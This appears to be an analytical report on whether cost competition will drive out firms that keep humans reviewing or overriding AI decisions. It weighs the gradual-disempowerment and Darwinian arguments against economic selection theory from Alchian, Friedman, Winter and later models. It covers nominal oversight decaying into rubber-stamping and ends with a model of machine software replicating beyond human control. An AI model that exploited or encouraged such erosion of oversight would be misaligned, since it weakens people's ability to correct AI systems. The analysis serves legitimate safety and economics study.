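# Does market competition eliminate firms that keep humans in control?

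## The claim that competition will remove human control from firms

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect market competition to push human decision-makers out of companies by favoring firms with lower costs. For example, two rival insurers might both use an AI system to settle claims. One pays staff to read each proposed settlement and approve or change it, while the other lets the system pay out on its own. If the reviewers cost more than they save, the insurer without them can charge less, or earn more on each policy and spend the extra profit on growth. Eventually most customers are with that insurer, even if both boards and most of the customers would have preferred to keep people in charge.

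Human control here means people in a firm making, reviewing, approving or overriding decisions that an AI system could make alone. This is slightly wider than the usual definition of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

Whether human control hurts a firm depends on how it affects profit. The net control cost is what control costs the firm minus what it earns or saves the firm, as a share of unit cost. Suppose an insurer without reviewers spends $20 to handle a claim, including the cost of mistakes. Reviewers would add $1 per claim and prevent 40 cents in wrong payments, so the net control cost would be 60 cents in $20, or 3%. If they prevented $1.50 in wrong payments instead, it would be minus 2.5%, and the insurer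 with reviewers would have lower costs than the one without.

A single figure for a whole firm can mislead, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of one AI agent, in which reviewing an action costs c and leaving it unreviewed brings an expected harm h. If errors stay where they occur, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing otherwise. If errors spread from one unreviewed action to another, with a strength β, and h is below c, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of one. When harm is about a third of the review cost, that share is 78% in the model, so people still check about a fifth of actions. When harm is 0.8 of the review cost, only 8% go unreviewed. These figures illustrate a conceptual model and are not estimates from any firm's accounts, but they suggest that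 some checks pay for themselves and that cost competition threatens only those that don't. It threatens more checks where the harm falls on outsiders, since the firm then has little reason to count it.

### The claim and its five premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the cost argument to firms as part of a larger thesis about society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought, and that this need weakens as AI replaces both. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Firms that maintain strict human oversight may become uncompetitive against firms that delegate more to AI. The paper also makes a general claim about decision-makers who face pressure to involve fewer people: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

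David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, put the point more strongly in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said competitive pressure would force the change even if everybody in the civilisation loved humans and wanted to keep them in power.

Hendrycks (2023) makes an earlier, openly Darwinian version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He describes companies whose staff check AI outputs carefully at first, then drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without a correction. In his account, companies that keep the checks lose to those that drop them, and companies with weaker AI designs copy the better ones. He is mainly concerned with selection among AI systems, with firms as the setting, so his argument needs some adapting before it applies to selection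 among firms.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that competitive pressure can lead companies to delegate more than they otherwise would. Plenty of room lies between "delegate more" and "eventually be displaced". To get from one to the other by way of market selection, five things have to hold:

1. Firms in the same industry differ in how much human control they keep.
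2. Human control lowers profit on balance.
3. Lower profit makes a firm grow more slowly or close.
4. Firms' practices persist as they grow, and other firms copy the practices of the successful.
5. No shelter lasts, and selection acts before conditions change.

Entry is the arrival of a new firm in an industry, and exit is a firm's departure, usually by closing. Productivity is output per unit of input, so an insurer that settles the same number of equally sound claims with fewer staff hours is more productive. A shelter is any condition that lets a firm avoid shrinking or closing while it bears a cost its rivals avoid. A patent, loyal customers, or a law that imposes the same cost on every firm could provide shelter.

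The first premise fails for some kinds of decision. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Fagan, a law professor, observes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion. Owners delegate to managers because circumstances change in ways that nobody can write into a rule beforehand. A manager told to buy materials at a fixed price, for example, would miss a fall in the market. As long as every firm keeps human executives, competition cannot favor firms that do without them. It can still favor some firms over others in lower-level work such as claims handling or customer support, where some firms have humans review decisions and others do not. Fagan expects fewer decisions to be left to managers, because delegating a decision to a manager loses value when a machine can compute it.

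In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and his co-authors left a premise unstated. He writes that people will set AI systems up to act autonomously because that is more efficient, and that those who refuse will lose to those who do it. This premise links the second premise to the third. It also assumes that human review puts a firm at a disadvantage, though in the insurers' case the reviewers could save money. He may well be right about AI systems far more capable than people, which are the systems he has in mind. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, says that at that stage a person's involvement slows the work down and adds errors that somebody has to correct. Review then has drawbacks and no benefit. The premise is much less certain for systems whose mistakes a competent reviewer can still catch.

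The third and fourth premises play the same roles as differential fitness and retention in Hendrycks's biological scheme. Economists have used similar reasoning about profit since the 1950s, when Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that surviving firms would behave like profit maximisers whatever their managers intended. How strongly the two premises hold matters as much as whether they are true. A firm with a 3% cost disadvantage might lose half its customers in two years or in forty, and a reviewing practice might survive a change of management or disappear with the person who set it up.

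The fifth premise also depends on how quickly selection works. If selection needs thirty years to remove reviewers from an industry, a new law, a run of expensive AI failures or a cheaper way of reviewing could reverse the cost difference in that time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and his co-authors' paper, raises a similar doubt. The critic asks how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" is compared with people's self-interested reasons not to lose control, and points out that governments can regulate companies and that there are not many big AI companies to coordinate. Those remarks concern the leaders of states and AI companies, and an ordinary industry with thousands of firms would find coordination harder. But the original argument gives only the direction of the pressure, and its strength needs to be measured for insurers as much as for heads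 of state.

### Selection, adaptation and anticipation

Human control could disappear from an industry in more than one way. In market selection, no firm changes its practices. The insurer with reviewers shrinks, the insurer without them grows, and new entrants arrive without reviewers. In adaptation, the same firms remain but change their practices. The first insurer dismisses its reviewers after seeing its rival's results or running its own trial. Anticipation is a form of adaptation in which the insurer dismisses its reviewers before any rival has gained a customer, because it expects AI to improve or rivals to undercut it.

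Selection is usually the slowest of these. If an industry were split evenly between firms with and without human control, and the firms without it grew by 3% a year while the others stood still, firms with human control would still hold about 43% of sales after ten years. The growth gap is invented, and how fast market share moves away from higher-cost firms has to be measured. But the example shows why slow exit would weaken the claim that competition removes human control through selection.

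It would do little against adaptation, because every firm in the industry could dismiss its reviewers within a year without a single closure. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models such a case. A fixed number N of identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to hand to AI. Automating a task saves the firm an amount s, less an integration cost that rises at a rate k with the share already automated. It also removes a worker's wage, which reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ. The firm bears only ℓ/N of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Rivals' decisions do not enter this calculation, so the choice is a strictly dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for the firm whatever the others do. Firms acting together to maximise their joint profit would instead choose (s − ℓ)/k.

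In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, no firm goes out of business, but the industry still automates more than its owners would like. With their illustrative values, firms in a market with very many competitors automate at twice the rate that would be best for the owners jointly. Putting the same values into their formula for two firms gives one and a half times that rate. A monopolist would automate at the jointly best rate, which is well above zero, so most of the incentive in the two-firm case is the cost saving, which would exist without any rival. The model is about jobs and consumer spending and does not include reviewers, so it supports the claim about human control only by analogy.

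There is some direct evidence of anticipation, again about jobs. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, report from a survey of executives that companies are cutting staff in expectation of what AI may soon do. According to Tom's Hardware, the survey reached more than 1,000 executives in December 2025, and the large majority of the changes they had made because of AI were based on its expected potential rather than improvements already seen. Executives' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, particularly when AI is a more flattering explanation for layoffs than poor sales. Still, if the accounts are even roughly honest, firms are cutting staff before competition has shown whether doing so helps them.

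Kulveit and his co-authors describe a related mechanism, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". In Duvenaud's version, investors would ask why they should keep funding human skills that will later earn less than a fully automated alternative. A firm that stops training claims reviewers in 2026 because it expects to automate their work may have nobody able to review claims in 2032, even if that forecast proves wrong.

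The distinction also matters for the alarming part of the claim, that humans will lose control even if nobody wants that. Adaptation requires a manager who is willing to change. A founder who is determined to keep people in charge, and who accepts a lower profit for it, can ignore a rival's better results. Only selection removes that founder's firm against the founder's will. Fear of selection can lead less determined managers to change, but that fear is justified only if firms like theirs do in fact shrink and close. When firms exit slowly, managers may still give up control because they want the extra profit or wrongly believe that their firm's survival depends on it. Managers who know that the threat is weak and would rather keep control have room to do so.

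### Losing jobs and losing control

Much of the evidence about AI in firms concerns the number of workers, which is a poor measure of human control. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recount that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. We can't tell from those numbers who now approves Block's decisions. An insurer could automate all its typing, filing and correspondence, dismiss two-thirds of its employees, and still have a person decide every claim.

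In the opposite case, which is harder to see from outside, a firm can keep every reviewer on the payroll while the software takes over the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues collect the evidence on how this happens. Users of AI agents get so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Long use of automation also erodes the skills reviewers need to catch mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the likely result, in which a person has nominal authority over decisions but accepts them without scrutiny.

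That decline can happen without competition, since reviewers at a monopoly also get tired. Reviewers who approve everything are paid as much as reviewers who catch errors but save the firm nothing, so the net control cost is highest where reviewers exercise the least control. If a firm with such reviewers then loses to a rival that has none, the market has eliminated some jobs but very little human control.

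Human ownership of a firm is also distinct from human control. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), doubts the disempowerment thesis partly because he expects a decentralised future with many checks and balances and "plenty of human ownership". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise argues that competition gives no reason for AI systems to own capital, since a human owner can compete perfectly well by letting them make money without oversight. Both may be right about who receives the profits, but a firm whose owner reviews and approves nothing still counts as having given up human control.

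Giving up control in this sense also differs from what AI safety researchers usually mean by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that phrase only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers can normally hire others, at least while people with the skill remain and the firm can afford them.

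## Alchian's and Friedman's argument that survivors behave like profit maximisers

The idea that competition can shape an industry regardless of what its managers want came out of a dispute about how managers set prices and hire staff. Textbook theory held that a firm expands until the cost of making one more unit (marginal cost) equals the income from selling it (marginal revenue). By the same logic, a firm hires until the last worker adds only as much revenue as they cost, so a rise in wages should lead it to employ fewer people.

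In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen did not set prices this way but used a rule of thumb that started from the full cost of production, as Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*. Richard Lester, a Princeton labour economist, opened the American side of the dispute in 1946 with a study of what motivates entrepreneurs, according to HET Website's *Richard A. Lester, 1908-1997*. The dispute grew out of survey findings that wages had almost no effect on how many workers a firm wanted.

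Fritz Machlup defended the textbooks' marginal analysis by comparing a manager to a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist would describe the manoeuvre using the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, while a real driver just judges the situation and overtakes. Two decades later, in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) added that such a theory can predict that fog will slow traffic without predicting whether any particular driver will slow down. He thought the dispute over marginal analysis had ended in a draw, since textbooks still taught it while journals kept publishing research on alternatives.

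Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) took neither side in the dispute between Lester and Machlup. As Alchian later described it to a conference, Lester argued that the theory was wrong because businessmen do not think in terms of marginal cost, and Machlup replied that they do and the theory was right. Alchian considered both positions irrelevant. His account was unfair to Machlup, whose example of a driver involves no calculation, but it explains why Alchian's own answer depends so little on what managers think.

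### Positive profit as the test of survival

Alchian began by conceding more than Lester had asked for. Following the economist Gerhard Tintner, he argued that managers cannot follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. Each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. Suppose an insurer expects to earn more on average if it dismisses its claims reviewers, but with some chance of heavy losses, and expects a smaller, steadier profit if it keeps them. Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which of two such choices maximises profit. The manager can still prefer one, but that preference depends on attitude to risk as well as on profit. No one can say which action would have earned the most until afterwards.

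Alchian had met the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Levallois reports that Alchian tested the standard formulas for predicting the labour needed to build aircraft and found an average error of 25% for a run of 1,000 aeroplanes. An insurer with forecasts that poor could not tell in advance whether human review would cost or save it 3%.

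Alchian therefore looked at which firms survive rather than at what their managers aim for. Firms stay in business if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses. The profit need not be the largest possible, and it can come from luck as well as calculation. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody is loafing.

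To show how this could work without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling after a while, even though none of the travellers knew. If the stations move to another road, travellers stranded on that road can start moving again, so the pattern of traffic changes without anybody changing route. Alchian said that in such cases the environment "adopts" the survivors, though an observer might think they had adapted to it. This report calls that adoption market selection.

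Alchian also borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show that surviving a long time proves little about skill. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. (The usual approximation for the chance of still playing after n tosses, √(2/πn), gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8.) So we can infer little about a company's methods from its surviving a century unless we know how many companies started.

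### Staffing that changes without any manager changing it

Alchian's wage example is the closest to the claim about human control. Suppose that real wages rise, an economist asks every firm in an industry how it responded, and every businessman says that he does not adjust his labour force. The textbook prediction that higher wages reduce the use of labour can still hold despite these answers, because firms differ in how much labour they use per unit of capital. After the wage rise, the firms that use less have relatively lower costs and a better chance of surviving. As higher-cost firms disappear, the average ratio of labour to capital among the remaining firms falls.

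In a hypothetical industry, fifty firms use four workers per machine and fifty use two, so the average is three. If half of the first group closes, the average drops to about 2.7. The industry now uses less labour per machine, even though everyone who answered the survey told the truth.

The argument about labour also applies to human reviewers. Suppose AI becomes so accurate that reviewers save insurers less than they cost, yet every insurer reports in a survey that it employs as many reviewers per thousand claims as before. The insurers with the most reviewers per claim now have the highest costs, so more of them close and the industry's average number of reviewers per claim falls. Competition could therefore still be removing human review even if no manager in the survey reports cutting it.

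The substitution still works only if insurers differ in how many reviewers they employ and reviewers cost more than they save. It also does not show how fast the average would fall, because Alchian did not estimate how many high-cost firms close in a year.

After making his point about chance, Alchian added managers who experiment and who copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, because he did not think real firms act blindly. He thought imitation also spares managers from having to decide for themselves, since innovations that go wrong become "inexcusable". An insurer might copy a thriving rival's automated claims desk for that reason, without knowing whether the automation contributed to the rival's success.

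### Friedman's stronger conclusion

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used a similar argument to defend the assumption of profit maximisation. He held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however badly its assumptions describe real managers. He thought asking businessmen what affects their decisions was about as good a test as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and had worked out the most profitable output, much as an expert billiards player makes shots as if he had done the mathematics.

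Friedman believed that firms behave as if they were maximising returns, partly because of selection. In a passage quoted at length in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014), he allows the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour to be "anything at all", including habit and chance. If the resulting behaviour happens to maximise returns, the firm prospers and acquires the means to expand. If it does not, the firm tends to lose resources and can continue only if somebody supplies more from outside. Firms that do not at least come close to maximising returns are therefore unlikely to stay in business for long.

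Friedman's claim goes further than Alchian's. Suppose the best possible way to settle a claim costs $18, but no insurer has found it. One insurer spends $20 a claim, another spends $20.60 because it pays for reviewers, and customers pay the equivalent of $21. On Alchian's test, both survive. If the price falls to $20.30, only the first survives, and it can keep spending $20 indefinitely unless another insurer does better. For Friedman's conclusion to hold, some insurer has to get near the $18 method, and the others have to lose resources until they match it or shut down. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary approaches to strategy rightly calls Alchian's claim much milder than Friedman's.

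Readers often merge Alchian's argument with Friedman's. Levallois, for example, says Alchian concluded that industries come to consist of maximising firms. Essential Scholars (2023) is closer to Alchian's text, and denies that he thought firms act as if they maximise profits. Alchian warned that an economist might be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms' actions to converge on those a firm with perfect foresight would have chosen. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, he wrote, can crawl to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a firm cannot compare this year's result with what another action would have produced.

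### Becker's irrational firms

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) shows that budget limits can make average purchases of a good fall when its price rises, even without rational choice or firm closures. If households split $100 at random between bread and milk, each priced at $1 a unit, they buy 50 units of bread on average. If bread rises to $2, nobody can buy more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25. Sundstrom (2014) points out that average bread purchases still fall if households are compensated for the price rise. With an extra $50, enough to buy their old average purchases of both goods, they buy 37.5 units of bread on average.

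Becker extended the argument to firms. In Encyclopedia.pub's summary, firms must respect a profit limit even if they are not rational. An insurer that earns $22 a claim and spends $20 on everything else can carry a net control cost of up to $2. If insurers choose at random within that limit, their net control cost averages $1. If competition brings the price down to $20.50, the limit falls to 50 cents and the average to 25 cents. Becker also considered actors who stick to past choices until they can no longer afford them. Such an insurer with a net control cost of 60 cents would keep all its reviewers at $22 a claim but have to cut back at $20.50.

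Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality. As Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Becker's consumers take market prices as given. The insurers' case also leaves the price unexplained, because somebody had to decide to lower it to $20.50. But even if we take that price as given, a budget limit only caps what firms can spend on human control. An insurer whose owner will accept almost no profit can keep spending the most the limit allows, so Becker's argument supports Friedman's conclusion less than Alchian's.

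### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter took Friedman's appeal to natural selection literally. *Optimisation and Evolution* (Hodgson, 1994) describes Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximisers.

Friedman allowed a firm's behaviour to come from chance, but selection can't make a practice more common if firms don't keep it. An insurer that happened to go without reviewers this year, grew, and then hired reviewers again has not made unreviewed claims more common. Borel's players illustrate the problem, since those still playing after ten years are no better at tossing coins than anyone else. Alchian's travellers avoid it because each stays on one road. Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, but copying between firms does not explain why a single firm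 keeps doing what it did last year. When the economist Edith Penrose criticised his use of biology, he replied that his theory stood independently of the analogy. That may be so, but it still needs firms whose practices persist. Winter later worked with Richard Nelson on a theory in which routines make practices persist.

Winter also questioned whether profitable firms expand. A profitable firm can afford to grow, but its owners may prefer dividends. If the insurer without reviewers saves 60 cents a claim and pays it all to shareholders, its prices stay the same and its rival loses no customers.

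New firms can also bring back practices that selection removes. Suppose that each year 10% of insurers with reviewers close, along with 5% of those without, and that a new firm replaces each one that closes. If half of the new firms start with reviewers, the share of insurers with reviewers settles at one-third, even though these insurers close twice as often as the others.

Finally, competition may be too weak to eliminate any firms. If the price is well above everybody's costs, the insurer with reviewers and the insurer without them both make a profit and survive, though one makes more than the other.

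### What a defender of the as-if argument can reply

A defender of the as-if argument, that economists may treat surviving firms as profit maximisers whatever their managers intend, could reply that economists mostly want to predict the direction of a change, and that imperfect inheritance and unhelpful entrants slow selection without reversing it. In the example with new firms, an industry that began evenly split would still end with fewer firms that use reviewers. I think this reply is right about the direction, but it gives up Friedman's stronger conclusion, because a third of the surviving firms in that industry permanently fail to maximise profit. Later theorems give the conditions under which survivors do maximise profit.

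Defenders of the profit-maximisation assumption had already conceded that it has limits where competition is weak. Machlup recommended it for industries where competition is effective, and accepted that other models may be needed where firms are few. Friedman thought that treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors would correctly predict the effect of a cigarette tax, but that the same assumption failed under price control in the Second World War. Perfect competitors whose costs rose under a fixed price would have produced less. The cigarette companies produced much more, which Friedman attributed mainly to their wish to protect their market shares and brands.

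Machlup's account of the theory's purpose also makes the theory harder to apply to human control. He wrote that economists could use it to predict how a wage increase would affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what price a particular corporation would charge. By analogy, they might use it to predict that insurers will employ fewer reviewers on average, but it would not follow that the last insurer with reviewers has to close.

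Manne and Zywicki offer a different defence, arguing that practices which look wasteful in a successful firm may be useful. Their examples include apparent redundancy in decision-making, which may check the biases of the people involved. A second person who approves claims could be such a check. If so, the survival of firms with human review is some evidence that review is worth its cost, and the as-if argument gives no reason to expect review to disappear.

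But the same reasoning would justify whatever practices happen to survive. An article in Evonomics accuses Friedman of "naïve adaptationism", the habit in biology of assuming that a trait exists because selection favoured it, without testing other explanations. One such explanation is luck, as with Alchian's coin-tossers. To learn whether reviewers help an insurer survive, we would need to compare insurers that have them with otherwise similar insurers that don't, including those that closed.

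### How long a firm with human control survives on Alchian's test

In Alchian's version of the argument, whether human control survives depends on what rivals do. He distinguished the probability that some firm tries a practice from the probability that the practice is viable once tried. As long as every insurer employs reviewers, none loses customers to a cheaper rival without them, however large the possible saving. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers gains an advantage only if it runs the rest of its business about as well as the others. An insurer with a net control cost of 3% can compete with a rival that has no reviewers but wastes 3% on bad software or expensive offices.

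That protection ends when a firm operates without reviewers, matches its rivals in everything else and uses the saving to cut prices. The insurer with reviewers must then save money elsewhere or find customers who will pay more for human decisions. If it can do neither, it earns less than its rival, but by Alchian's test it survives until the lower prices turn its profit into a loss.

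## When surviving firms are profit maximisers and when they are not

Friedman's conclusion holds in a simple enough model. Suppose every firm can use the same technology, prices never change, and firms pay for growth out of the profits they keep. The firm that earns the most on its capital then grows fastest and ends up with nearly all the industry's capital. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace this version of the argument to Winter and Nelson and point out that fixed prices and a common technology guarantee that one way of running a firm is always the most profitable. An insurer with a net control cost of 3% would dwindle in such an industry.

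Economists have since built models that include luck, changing prices, outside investors, market power and imitation. The surviving firms in these models are often not the profit maximisers Friedman expected.

### Why long-run growth depends on the logarithm

When profit is uncertain, economists usually take "maximise profit" to mean maximising expected profit, the average of the possible profits weighted by their probabilities. But the firm with the highest expected profit may not grow fastest. For example, suppose a firm takes a gamble each year that is equally likely to raise its capital by 50% or cut it by 40%. Its expected growth is 5% a year, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90.

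Suppose a firm is equally likely each year to grow by 50% or shrink by 40%. Over a long period it will have about as many good years as bad ones, so it will shrink by about 5% a year, and a firm that grows by a certain 2% a year will almost surely overtake it. Because growth multiplies from year to year, the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the long-run rate, which is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.053 for the first firm and ln 1.02 = 0.020 for the second. An insurer whose reviewers lower its expected profit can therefore still outgrow a rival that has none, if the reviewers also prevent rare large losses.

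Blume and Easley applied the criterion to a market in 1992. Their traders buy securities that each pay out only if a particular event happens, and each trader follows a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among the securities. Suppose there is a 60% chance of rain each day, and that one security pays $1 if it rains, another pays $1 if it stays dry, and each costs 50 cents. A trader who maximises expected profit puts everything on rain and loses it all on the first dry day. A trader who puts 60% on rain and 40% on dry weather has a much lower expected profit, but her wealth grows by about 2% a day in the long run.

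In the actual model, the traders' purchases set the prices. A trader who saves at least as large a share as anyone else, and divides it according to the true probabilities, eventually owns everything. She behaves as if she valued wealth by its logarithm. Blume and Easley note that traders who rationally pursue other aims can lose all their wealth to traders whose rules fit no rational plan. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proves a similar result for biological populations that face risk.

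The logarithm loses this special role if traders choose their savings rationally and markets are complete, so that people can trade claims on every possible event. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, only those with correct beliefs survive, if there are any. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to a wide class of economies with complete markets. They explain that traders with mistaken beliefs sell their claims on futures they think impossible, and so have nothing when one of those futures occurs. How much a trader dislikes risk does not affect survival.

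These results bear on human control because investors decide which firms get capital. Investors who wrongly believed that reviewers raise profits might finance insurers that employ reviewers. With complete markets, those investors would gradually lose their wealth and the insurers would lose their funding, but with incomplete markets they can survive. In one of Blume and Easley's cases, over-optimistic investors bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed investors prefer to spend now and save too little to keep their wealth. No real market offers a claim on every way an insurer's software might fail, so incomplete markets are the more realistic case. But they could equally protect investors who are too optimistic about insurers without reviewers.

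### Patient owners and changing prices

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that cannot raise outside money. Each firm has one owner, who decides how much of its revenue to consume and how much to spend on next period's inputs. If the owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit drives out any firm with a consistently lower return.

The condition about patience matters a great deal. Suppose an insurer that keeps human reviewers takes in $1.05 for every dollar it spends, and a rival without them takes in $1.07. If the first owner reinvests 97% of revenue and the second 95%, the first insurer grows by about 1.9% a period and the second by about 1.7%. A founder who accepts smaller dividends can therefore pay for human control and still gain market share, until a rival appears whose owner is just as patient.

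A different problem is that changing prices can eliminate the more efficient firms. Blume and Easley give an example with four firms, each making a different mix of two goods from the same input. Firms 1 and 2 each specialise in one of the goods, and together they can produce more of both than firms 3 and 4 can. When consumers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, a small surplus of one makes its price collapse. The specialised firms then swing between large profits and large losses, while firms 3 and 4 are less affected because their output is more mixed. If the goods are complementary enough, only the two inefficient firms survive. In a related simulation, an entrant with firm 1's technology loses its capital to firms 3 and 4 even if it starts with a third of the industry's total.

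This case is extreme, since few industries have both demand that rigid and no outside finance. A merger of firms 1 and 2 would also reverse the outcome. Still, the example refutes the general claim that an efficient firm must eventually displace inefficient ones, because which firm is most profitable can depend on which other firms are operating.

### Firms that pay out too much to survive

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) reaches a conclusion almost opposite to Friedman's. In their model, a firm's capital rises with its partly random earnings and falls when its owner withdraws money. The firm fails when the capital runs out. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future withdrawals, discounted for delay, because investors gain nothing from earnings the firm never pays out.

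An owner who maximises profit in this sense leaves all earnings in the firm until its capital reaches a certain level, then withdraws everything above that level. Beyond that point, another dollar is worth more to the owner withdrawn than kept in the firm as protection against bankruptcy. But because the firm's capital never rises above that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it. The firm is therefore certain to fail, and the expected time to failure is finite.

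A less greedy owner may never fail. If a firm earns m a year on average with variance s, pays out a constant w that is less than m, and starts with capital y, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s].

Suppose an insurer starts with $50 million, earns an average of $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $10 million, and pays its owner $8 million a year. Its chance of surviving forever is 86%. If it employs human reviewers at a net cost of $1 million a year, its average earnings fall to $9 million and its chance of survival falls to 63%. That chance returns to 86% if the owner takes $1 million less each year, or if the reviewers halve the variance of earnings. So human control doesn't have to make a firm less likely to survive, but the money for it has to come from either the owner's payout or the firm's reserves.

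Dutta and Radner argue that investors would refuse to fund such an owner only if every funded firm had to earn the highest return possible. If a firm could return $1.30 in present value for each dollar invested and the market requires $1.10, the owner can promise investors the $1.10 and use the rest for other aims. This surplus exists as long as firms differ in productivity and copying the best one is limited or takes even a short time.

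As new firms keep entering the market, those that never fail accumulate, and profit maximisers become a negligible fraction of the total. This can take a very long time. Suppose ten profit maximisers enter the market each year and last 20 years on average, and one firm that will never fail also enters each year. About 200 profit maximisers are then in business at any time, so the permanent firms need about 200 years to match them in number and about 1,800 years to make up 90% of the total.

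We also can't infer much about who serves the customers from the number of firms of each kind. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which survivors with other aims outnumber the profit maximisers, but the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth. Their own model leaves out competition for customers and takeovers, though a hostile bidder might well target a firm with large reserves. The model shows that profit maximisers are not the only firms that can last, but it gives an insurer with reviewers little reason to expect to outlive its rivals within a human lifetime.

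### Hurting rivals and copying them

If survival depends on doing better than competitors, a firm can gain by giving up some profit to make its rivals lose more. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour and shows that firms that practise it can defeat profit maximisers when firms have market power.

For example, suppose two insurers have equal costs, and the margin on each policy is $120 minus $10 for every thousand policies they sell between them. If each sells 4,000, the margin is $40 and each earns $160,000. Neither can raise its own profit by selling more or fewer. If the first insurer sells 5,000 anyway, the margin falls to $30, so the first earns $150,000 and the second earns $120,000.

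The first insurer could even keep some human control and still earn more than its rival. With reviewers who cost a net $5 per policy, it would earn $125,000 on its 5,000 policies. It loses this advantage once the rival also expands to 5,000 policies, because the insurer with reviewers then earns $75,000 and the rival earns $100,000. Spite also doesn't help a firm pass Alchian's test of positive profit. It helps only if survival depends on relative profit, as it might if investors moved their money to whichever insurer earned more.

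Imitation can push firms in the same direction without any spite. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), Fernando Vega-Redondo models identical firms that set their output by copying whichever firm earned the most in the last round, and very occasionally experiment at random. In the insurers' case, the second insurer copies the first, which earned more by selling 5,000 policies. If either then tried 6,000, it would earn more than its rival, and the rival would copy it. At 6,000 policies each, the margin is zero. An insurer that cut back to 5,000 would earn $50,000, but its rival would earn $60,000, so nobody would copy the cut. Vega-Redondo proves that, as experiments become very rare, such an industry spends nearly all its time at the output where price equals marginal cost, even with only two firms.

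That result makes human control harder to pay for, because an insurer with a positive net control cost loses money once the price falls to its rivals' costs. The result depends on adaptation, since no firm has to close for the price to fall, and on managers who copy without working out how their own output affects the price. Managers who did work it out would stop at 4,000 policies each and keep a margin that could pay for reviewers. And if imitators copied everything about the most profitable insurer, including its staffing, they would copy the insurer that had reviewers and earned $125,000, rather than its rival that earned $120,000.

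### Machines that make more of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which every firm maximises profit and consumers can still end up with nothing. In the model, machines work for firms rather than competing with people as AI systems do in Hendrycks's argument, and selection acts on the machines' software.

Each firm buys one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The total supply of electricity is fixed. The machine's software divides its output between consumer goods and new machines, and copies its own code onto every machine it builds. People can cut off the electricity but cannot rewrite the code. The economy needs one new machine to replace each old one, so efficient software builds exactly one and uses the rest of the output for consumer goods.

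Suppose a copying error creates software that builds 1.1 machines. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the software's descendants receive as much electricity as any others, and after 50 generations there are 117 of them for each original. The firm that runs such a machine may lose nothing, because it can sell the extra machines as well as consumer goods. Ordinary competition between firms therefore gives nobody a reason to stop the error from spreading.

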